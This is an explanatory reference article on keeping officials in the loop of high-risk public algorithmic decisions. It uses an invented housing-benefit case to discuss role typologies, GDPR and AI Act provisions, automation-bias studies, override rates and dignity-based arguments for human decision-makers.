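# The human in the loop in high-risk public decisions: the roles officials are given and why disputes gather around them

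## Who is the human in the loop in a public decision, and what is that person for?

A human in the loop is a person who must act on an algorithm's output before it takes effect as a decision. Public agencies rely on such people when software helps them decide whom to investigate and whom to grant or refuse a benefit. The software usually produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation. An official reads it, perhaps alongside the rest of the file, and makes the decision in the agency's name. Many of these systems are high-risk, meaning that their errors can seriously harm safety or fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act lists the categories of system that legally count as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits.

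The idea of keeping a person in the process is partly a reaction to earlier attempts to minimise human intervention. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, trace it back to the expert systems of the 1960s and 1970s, such as MYCIN and DENDRAL, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules. Their designers thought human intervention inefficient or inconsistent. Public failures followed. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, produced racially biased results, and IBM's Watson Health gave unsafe advice on cancer treatment. By the mid-2010s many researchers and developers preferred to combine the machine's efficiency with human judgement, and legislators have since made this a legal duty. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law already governs such arrangements, cite a count of more than forty government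 policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions or oversight of them.

In an invented case, Marta works irregular shifts in a bakery and claims housing benefit. She is the decision subject, the person the agency is deciding about. Two years ago, a policymaker at the agency chose to target payments that looked likely to be wrong and set the threshold at a risk score of 70 out of 100. A developer at a contractor built the model that produces the score and decided to count large swings in monthly income as a sign of risk. Marta's employer reports one month's pay late, so two months' wages appear in the record together, and her claim scores 83. The caseworker, the official who handles the case first, sees the score and a short list of factors. Her rent money will go out as usual unless he confirms a hold, which he does, with forty other claims to get through that day.

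Marta receives a letter. An adviser at a tenants' charity, the outside helper, works out what happened and helps her write an objection. Five weeks later a reviewer, who re-examines decisions after an objection, opens the file. Of these six people, only the caseworker was in the loop when the payment stopped. He, the reviewer and the adviser are intermediaries, people who stand between the system and Marta.

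### In, on and out of the loop

The caseworker is in the loop because the payment cannot stop until he acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this position to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution.

If the software instead stops the payment at midnight unless the caseworker cancels the hold first, he is on the loop. He monitors the process and can intervene, but it finishes without him if he does nothing. Baum and Laux compare him to a switch. If the software stops the payment and no official looks at the decision until Marta complains, the agency's staff are out of the loop, and a person reviews the decision only on request.

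The gate and the switch can look almost identical on a screen. A well-known scale of automation levels puts a computer that acts "if the human approves" just one step below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a difference in kind, because it changes the person's causal role in the decision. If the caseworker never gets round to Marta's file, she keeps her rent money under a gate but loses it under a switch.

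Authors define the human in the loop quite differently. Crootof and colleagues include anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, even many people whom others would place "on" the loop, and call a human "off" the loop when nobody oversees the process. Wagner and colleagues adopt a still broader definition, which covers any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated process at strategic points. The narrow definition has the advantage that anyone can check whether it applies by removing the person and seeing whether a decision still comes out.

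Having a person in the loop does not mean that the person does the job well. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count people who only rubber-stamp decisions as humans in the loop, because the law often puts people in that position. For Baum and Laux, a compulsory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes. To judge whether the person's involvement is meaningful, Wagner and colleagues suggest asking which options the person has, what data the person can see, whether there is enough time, and what liability comes with the choice. Marta's caseworker chooses between two buttons, sees a score with a few factors, and has only minutes to decide, and his name goes at the bottom of the letter.

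### Where the discretion went

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of officials like this caseworker in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have considerable discretion in how they do so. They never have enough time or money to meet demand, and the rules they apply are too many, or too vague, to settle each case. So they develop routines for deciding whom to see first, whose word to take and when to overlook a missed deadline. Lipsky argued that these choices add up to the policy the public experiences. If one caseworker telephones the employer before stopping a housing benefit payment and another does not, their claimants face different policies in practice, even though both caseworkers can cite the same regulation.

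Automation moved part of this discretion to the people who turn a statute into data definitions and decision rules. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the shift in 2002, drawing on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In their account, the street-level agency first became a "screen-level" one, where officials type facts into fields and software steers the outcome. It then became a "system-level" one, where software handles most cases from start to finish and the remaining staff mostly answer questions and deal with objections. In Marta's agency, caseworkers used to judge whether an uneven income was suspicious, one file at a time. The developer decided it once for every claimant, quite possibly without thinking of it as a policy choice. The threshold of 70 is also a policy choice, because it determines how many people get a letter.

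Some discretion remains, since the caseworker could still have picked up the telephone. Some legislators also try to prevent software from exercising any judgement. Finnish law, for example, allows public bodies to automate only decisions that require no case-by-case discretion.

Some policymakers and developers fit Baum and Laux's category of "anticipatory" involvement, in which someone sets the limits within which a system will operate, watches how it behaves and revises the limits in response. Such a person is on the loop even if she never reviews an individual case. Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as just design. By that test, the policymaker has a corrective role if she looks at the figures every quarter and can move the threshold. If the contract froze the threshold at 70, she has no such role, and her earlier decision is now a fixed part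 of the software.

People in these positions find it hard to say who holds the power. At a conference on algorithmic fairness in July 2025, two doctoral researchers, Isabella Banks and Jacqueline Kernahan, asked participants to play developers, users and decision subjects in a health case and a welfare case. *Interactive workshop* (2025), an account from AlgoSoc, the Dutch research programme to which both belong, reports that each group thought it had little control and assumed the others had more, although everyone had read the same handout. This was a role-play with a self-selected audience, and the organisers wrote the account, so it is suggestive at most. The same thing could happen in Marta's agency, where the caseworker could defer to the model, the developer to the policymaker's specification, and the policymaker to the caseworker who confirmed the hold.

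### Nine possible jobs

An agency or legislature that wants a person in the process should be able to say what that person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues complain that it rarely can. They blame the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they read such lists and assume that adding a person to a machine will produce the strengths of both. The combination creates its own problems, such as clumsy handovers, poor interfaces and people without the training for the task. As a first step towards a remedy, Crootof and colleagues set out nine roles that a human in the loop might play, though they say the list is not exhaustive.

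- Corrective: the person makes the outcome more accurate by catching plain mistakes, by adjusting a result that does not suit the particular case, or by countering bias.
- Resilience: the person is a backstop when the system malfunctions, or can shut it down in an emergency.
- Justificatory: the person supplies reasons, so that those affected can accept the decision or work out how to dispute it.
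- Dignitary: the person's involvement protects the people affected from treatment as mere objects or data.
- Accountability: somebody is legally liable or morally responsible for the result. This can be fair, or it can be a way of finding a scapegoat.
- Stand-in: the person is proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it helps.
- Friction: human slowness puts a brake on a process whose speed can do harm.
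- "Warm body": the person is there to keep a human job in existence.
- Interface: the person connects the system with the people who have to deal with it, by entering their information, translating its jargon or passing on its conclusions.

One official can hold several of these roles at once, and the roles require different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who is to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is to justify a decision must understand how the machine reached it, but does not need the power to change it. Someone who is there to absorb blame needs neither. Marta's caseworker can change the result, so in principle he can correct errors. He would struggle to justify the decision, because he cannot see from a bare list of factors why an uneven income should count against a bakery worker.

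The roles can also conflict. A legislature may keep a person in the process for the sake of dignity even when accuracy suffers, a trade-off that Crootof and colleagues consider debatable. A profession that wants to protect its jobs may argue that only its members can catch the machine's errors. That argument may be right, but it tends to crowd out other remedies, such as demanding a better algorithm. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many of the humans now in loops are stand-ins, though they give no count.

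Their list is written from the standpoint of a regulator deciding whether to put a person in the loop, and it covers drones, trains and hospitals as well as welfare offices. Some of the nine roles hardly matter to Marta, who has no stake in whether the caseworker's job survives automation. She needs to know whether anyone will look at her situation, who will answer for the mistake, whether anyone will take her side, and whom she can phone.

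Four roles, grouped this way for this reference, correspond to those concerns. A dignity safeguard makes sure that someone who can understand a person's situation judges them as an individual. This is close to the dignitary role but includes some of the corrective role, because judging Marta as an individual includes noticing that her payroll data arrived late. An accountability allocator establishes who must answer for a decision, whether or not that person controlled it, and matches the accountability role almost exactly.

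A point of human contact is someone the decision subject can reach and question, and who will listen. The interface role is the most similar, but its holder helps people to use the system, whereas Marta wants somebody who will listen to her. Crootof and colleagues treat the interface role as an edge case because its holder may only appear to be in the loop. AlgoSoc listed eight roles when it summarised the typology for its workshop, leaving out only the interface role.

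The fourth is the advocate, who helps the decision subject put their case, from inside or outside the agency. None of the nine roles matches the advocate, largely because the typology covers people who take part in making a decision, and the charity adviser takes no part in this one. The idea of the official or helper as advocate comes from two other literatures. One is on contestability, the degree to which a decision process is open and responsive to people who dispute it. The other is on front-line officials, and includes Lipsky, who held that the public expects them to be advocates as well as gatekeepers.

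### What the rules require

European data protection law covered this subject first. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that Article 22 is worded as an individual right but operates as a general prohibition. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In these cases, she writes, the person may obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

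The paragraph that grants those three rights refers only to the exceptions for contract and consent, but public agencies mostly act under an authorising law. A law that authorises automated decisions must instead contain "suitable measures" of its own. A recital names human intervention as one of these measures, but recitals explain the Regulation without binding anyone. How strong Marta's rights would be against a fully automated benefits system therefore depends a good deal on the statute in her country.

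Adding a token human does not exempt a decision from the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, as Levitina summarises them, say that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers information besides the machine's output. She adds that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the human's part in the decision, so people must rely on whichever official the organisation provides.

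Oddly, if the caseworker's involvement was meaningful, Article 22 does not apply to Marta's case, and she loses the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision that come with it. She keeps whatever appeal national administrative law gives her. Levitina warns that organisations may also read the rules narrowly and not tell people that automation played a part, in which case Marta would have little reason to suspect that a scoring model was used. Her protection can therefore depend heavily on whether a human really decided, and the EU's Court of Justice has already held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

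The current wording of Article 22 still applies, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. By March 2026 a draft compromise in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed those changes. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation after the AI part of the package had become law.

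The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act puts into statute an idea that rests on guidelines in the EU. It is also more permissive than EU law, keeping a general restriction only for significant decisions that draw on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An agency may automate other significant decisions if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

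The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a matter of product safety and divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Under Article 26, as AlgoSoc summarises it, the deployer, here the benefits agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

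AlgoSoc notes that the overseer of a decision-support system will typically be its user, so in Marta's case it is again the caseworker. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop, while they themselves understand oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act as a task for someone on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene. The caseworker holds both positions, so he must supervise a process he is part of. Baum and Laux treat this double role as a design problem in its own right.

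The two laws also differ in purpose. The stated aim of human oversight in the AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That aim was already in the 2021 draft, where Crootof and colleagues read it as a mixture of corrective and dignitary goals. They find it odd that a product safety framework should have to deal with injuries to dignity.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system may ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Such an explanation covers how the output came about, but Article 86 offers much less justification, meaning reasons why the decision is right under a rule. Marta could learn that a swing in her income raised her score, but that would not settle whether a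 swing in income is a proper ground for stopping somebody's rent money.

Not all of this applies yet. The AI part of the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. According to White & Case, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as public services, policing and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. The law also softens the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

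Public agencies may have even longer. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. This deadline comes from a transitional rule for systems already on the market, so an agency that bought its scoring model years ago and has not significantly changed its design could have until then to comply.

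White & Case say that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 14 and 26 but not Article 86. On that reading, the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how much a claimant can do with the right before December 2027.

None of these provisions names a role for the human in the loop, so the roles in the right-hand column below are inferred from what each provision requires.

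| Rule | What it provides | Role it mainly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | No significant decision by automated means alone, with exceptions | Dignity safeguard |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention on request, a chance to express a view and to contest | Point of human contact; corrective |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A test of "meaningful human involvement", with safeguards where it is absent | Dignity safeguard; point of human contact |
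| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can understand, override and stop | Corrective; resilience |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Corrective; to a lesser degree accountability allocator |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's part in a decision | Justificatory; at most a weak form of human contact |

The advocate does not appear in the table. A right to contest a decision is most useful to someone who can frame an objection, and Marta could do that because a charity happened to have an adviser free. The corrective role, however, is part of most of these provisions, even those that lawyers usually defend on grounds of dignity. They assume that an official can tell, in a few minutes, that a score of 83 is wrong.

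## Can officials catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Marta's caseworker can catch the mistake in her file only if he recognises that the score of 83 is wrong and has the power to release her payment. His other possible roles depend on the same two abilities. If he cannot tell that her payroll record is misleading, he is not judging her as an individual, however carefully he reads it. If she telephones, he can be patient and polite but can only repeat what is on his screen. He has no reason to take her side inside the agency, because he sees nothing to object to. He is still answerable for the error because his name is on the letter, even though he had no way to find it.

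Her score could be wrong in several ways, some much easier for him to spot than others. The late payroll entry is an error in the data, which he could find by opening the wage record or ringing the employer. The choice to treat uneven income as a warning sign may be a flaw in the model, but he could not tell that from her file. If the model flags shift workers far more often than office staff with equally sound claims, he cannot see that in any single file, because the pattern only appears across thousands.

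### Green's critique

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, which broadly means that the official can disagree with the output, understands how the system works and weighs all the relevant information. Green objects that the documents assume people can provide this oversight and rarely cite evidence that they can.

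Most of the evidence he gathered suggests that officials cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. In experiments, people often follow bad predictions and discount good ones, so they tend to depart from the algorithm in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of a model's output have sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. A score may also influence people who do not simply obey it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider.

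Some of these departures may not be mistakes. A judge can detain a defendant for good reasons that the tool does not measure. That defense is harder to make when judges treat Black and white defendants with equal scores differently.

Green's second argument is that adding a human overseer makes an algorithm seem legitimate and safe to adopt without resolving policymakers' doubts about it. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that must never do so. *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology article in In-Mind, offers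 some support for his worry about false reassurance, citing a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved.

Green accepts that better design and training could probably improve oversight, but says that how much is an open empirical question. He also thinks that even perfect error-catching would leave some systems unjust, such as those that extend surveillance, and would make them harder to oppose. His case against oversight as a form of quality control is weaker if the failures he lists come mainly from poor working conditions, which an agency could change. His objection to unjust systems would still hold, because it does not depend on what officials can do.

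### Automation bias and selective adherence

Research on automation bias began with pilots and control-room operators. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The caseworker who confirmed Marta's hold made an error of commission. Behind both kinds of error is an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly.

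Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 experiment in its September 2025 review of the evidence, *TechDispatch #2/2025*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

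Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also looked for automation bias in public administration, in three experiments in the Netherlands published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants may still have followed bad advice from both sources.

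The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Selective adherence could make decisions unequal even if the model made the same number of errors for every group, because officials would correct more of the errors for some groups than for others.

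The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly because of a discriminatory risk model. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence is not inevitable, but the scandal's effect may not last.

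*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest recent experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers measured the effort and trustworthiness of about 500 people in a laboratory and used the data to train two recommendation systems. The "generic" system was designed only for accuracy and favoured men and Germans. The other was designed to be fair with respect to gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, either unaided or with recommendations from one of the systems.

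Participants were as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one. With the generic system, their choices shifted against women and Italians. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, but they still overrode it in line with their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

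None of these professionals was deciding a benefit claim. Those interviewed found the set-up relevant to real-life situations, but had reservations about which candidate characteristics it included, how it weighted them and how it presented the recommendations. The failure to tell the two systems apart is still a serious problem for oversight rules that rely on individual officials to stop discrimination. This failure is also to be expected if people judge recommendations one at a time, since each can look reasonable even when the overall pattern is unfair.

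One possible remedy is to tell people how biased an algorithm's recommendation is. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that doing so made decisions fairer in a laboratory experiment. Non-experts made parole decisions alone, then with an AI recommendation, and then with a recommendation plus an indication of whether its bias was low or high. The researchers simulated the bias levels, so participants received a clearer warning than an agency could easily give its staff.

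### The child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses county administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. When the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory" label. A worker can still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

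The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. Creating such errors on purpose in live child-protection cases would be unethical, but the accident made it possible to study them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score on the worker's screen with the score the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports that the law did not require workers to investigate.

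Workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. They investigated 66% of all cases shown with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those shown with it because of the fault.

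They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been well founded. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the under-scored group, compared with 15% of the rest.

When the score was too high, as Marta's was, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear difference except in the highest bracket. Even there, more than half of the wrongly labelled families faced an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since hotline workers consider more than the risk score. Still, the workers were better at noticing danger the tool had missed than at dismissing false alarms, which is the ability a benefits agency needs more if it relies on caseworkers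 to protect claimants from wrongful suspicion.

The study is also limited because it mostly measures whether workers came closer to the score a fault-free model would have shown, and that score could itself be wrong about a child. The fault was an error in the data, and workers could often see the correct records elsewhere. They might not have noticed a badly designed model whose inputs were all correct. Green acknowledges the hotline result but sets it against other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. The hotline result does rule out the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that officials cannot recognise a wrong score, because it shows that at least some can if they have something to check it against.

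### Why the screeners could do it

The hotline workers had information the model lacked, because they had taken the call. They could also open the administrative records behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the workers' success, along with having time to use it and having learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

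Marta's caseworker sees a score and a list of factors, both drawn from the same payroll data. If that data is wrong, the list will make the error look more convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the system's recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. An explanation of how the model reached its output is useful, but it does not give the official a second source of evidence about the person.

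Checking also takes time. If the caseworker has 41 claims to get through in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, he has about eleven minutes for each, and one call to a baker who is slow to answer could take all eleven. Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that people rely more heavily on automated advice when they are short of time or the task is complex. An agency that buys a scoring model to process claims faster may therefore leave its staff too little time to catch the model's mistakes.

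Even an official who spots an error may not be free to act on it. The EDPS includes the belief that the human operator really has the authority to decide in its list of a dozen flawed assumptions about human oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

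Targets can have a similar effect without any ban. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. Management rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many passed them on without proper review. The EDPS describes this as a problem of intentions, because staff had the power to override the system but worked towards a goal that conflicted with protecting claimants. The Joint Research Centre found something similar in its interviews with bankers and recruiters.

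Officials also need to find out when they were wrong. Marta's caseworker will probably never learn what the reviewer decided five weeks later, so he may confirm the next hold on a bakery worker for the same reason. Even if he hears about successful objections, he won't learn about mistakes in cases where nobody objected. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The EDPS cites research that found less automation bias among people whose training exposed them to actual system failures.

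In many systems, an official who agrees with the output clicks a button, while one who disagrees has to write a justification or ask a supervisor. Allegheny County's rule for mandatory cases works this way. If judges override a tool to detain more Black defendants, or recruiters override a fair system to suit their own preferences, somebody should ask them why. But requiring reasons only for disagreement also discourages useful corrections, and an official who is tired or unsure will find it easier to agree. It also makes the record misleading, because supervisors can criticise the reasons given for every departure but have no reasons to examine when officials agree. An agency can reduce the imbalance by asking for brief reasons in a sample of cases where the official agreed.

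### How to read an override rate

Agencies and auditors often use the share of outputs that officials override as a sign of whether oversight works. An external audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone cannot show why they did so. The EDPS notes that such a high figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers exercised independent judgement.

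Suppose a benefits model makes 1,000 recommendations, each to pay or to hold, and each case has a right answer. An official who overrides a recommendation corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. In the first three rows below, the override rate is 5%.

| Model and official | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong final decisions |
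|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good model, attentive official | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, passive official | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| Good model, official with poor judgement | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Good model, official who overrides often | 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 |

The attentive official in the first row and the passive one in the second have the same override rate, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves 250. The official in the third row leaves twice as many errors as the model would have made alone. A high override rate is not reassuring either. The official in the last row overrides 20% of recommendations and catches every mistake, but he introduces so many new ones that claimants would have been better off with the model alone.

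These numbers also show what is wrong with demanding more overrides. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often, which in effect requires officials to disagree regularly. An agency could meet that requirement with the official in the last row. Green argues that policymakers who trust an algorithm only if people often override it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

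An agency learns more by measuring separately how often officials override wrong outputs and how often they override right ones. The hotline study comes close to doing this. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of those the fault had produced, so they could partly distinguish false labels from correct ones, but they let most of the false ones stand. To calculate the two rates, an agency has to establish the right answer independently for a sample of cases, including those in which the official agreed with the model. Successful objections are a poor substitute because they leave out claimants who had no adviser to help them object and those who received money by mistake and had no reason to complain.

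## Does a human decision-maker protect the dignity of the person affected?

A benefits agency might find that its scoring model makes fewer mistakes alone than when caseworkers can override it. Some lawyers and philosophers would still want an official to decide Marta's claim, because they think a machine's decision can wrong her even when it is correct. They often call this wrong an injury to her dignity, but the word has no settled meaning. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a survey that found American Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses, and he considers it useful only once a fuller theory says what it means. There have been at least three attempts to provide such a theory, and each would require something different of the official.

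### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the principle that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. He finds this principle implicit in many defences of human judgement. His argument also assumes that a model trained on past cases can only compare and generalise. Marta's score of 83, for example, means roughly that claims with wage records like hers have often turned out to be wrong. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, draws a similar contrast in the courts between predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from patterns in a population, and the law, which has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

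Huq traces one version of this demand to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, but he doubts that it separates machines from people. Good human judgement also relies on generalisations, and a caseworker who distrusts uneven incomes probably learned to from earlier claimants. A developer can give a model detailed evidence about the individual, too.

He does accept that statistical evidence has a weakness when the question is what somebody has already done. He illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If both turn out to be wrong, only the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight, because only her belief depended on the colour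 of the screen.

Huq thinks this difference matters to deterrence, and perhaps to blame. But he thinks it cannot support a general right to a human decision, because most public uses of machine learning are predictions and the interest in deterrence belongs to the state. Marta's case is harder to dismiss because, although her score looks like a prediction, whether her claim is in order is already a fact. An honest claimant and a dishonest one with the same wage record would both score 83, so she can reasonably object that she lost her rent money on evidence that would look the same whether or not she was honest.

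Like the friend who looks at the screen, a caseworker who rings the bakery is checking the facts. Software could do the same by checking the payment date with the employer, so Marta's objection is to the evidence and does not by itself require a human. The case for human judgement is stronger when an applicant's circumstances resemble no earlier case and somebody has to decide how much weight to give them.

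### Role-reversible judgement

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that humans decide more accurately to weaken as machines improve, so they argue from democratic equality instead. They hold that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that the decision-maker and the person affected could in principle change places. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant, and they think this knowledge changes the act of judging. Because a machine cannot stand trial, they conclude that the legal system will not be ready for machine jurors until it also has machine defendants.

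Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. If its purpose were to restrain cruelty, for instance, a machine that was never cruel would not need it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, further defend role-reversibility by arguing that being able to change places makes mercy easier. They regard mercy as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

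Huq objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But a person can be entitled to a judge who is capable of mercy without being entitled to mercy itself, much as a job applicant can be entitled to fair consideration without being entitled to the job.

The argument is less useful in a benefits office. Marta's caseworker could lose his job and claim housing benefit himself, so the roles are reversible. The same is true of nearly every official, careful or not. Role-reversibility is therefore a reason to prefer a person to a machine, but it does little to distinguish a good caseworker from a bad one.

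### Reasons and replies

The third argument is that people are owed reasons from someone whose mind their reply could change. Huq finds its main premises in the work of two American legal scholars. Frederick Schauer wrote that giving reasons shows respect for the person affected and is "a way of opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". Frank Michelman described the value of being told why an official is treating you unfavourably and of having had a part in the decision. The conclusion also depends on the premise that a conversation counts for little if nothing said in it can change the result. If Marta's reply is that her employer reported her wages late, she needs to give it to someone who might then release the payment.

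Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court turns away an appeal or a legislature passes a statute. He adds that the people who built the model had reasons for choosing its purpose, its data and the factors it uses. This fairly answers the charge that a machine's decisions are arbitrary, but it gives Marta no one to reply to, because the developer had settled on those reasons before her wages arrived late.

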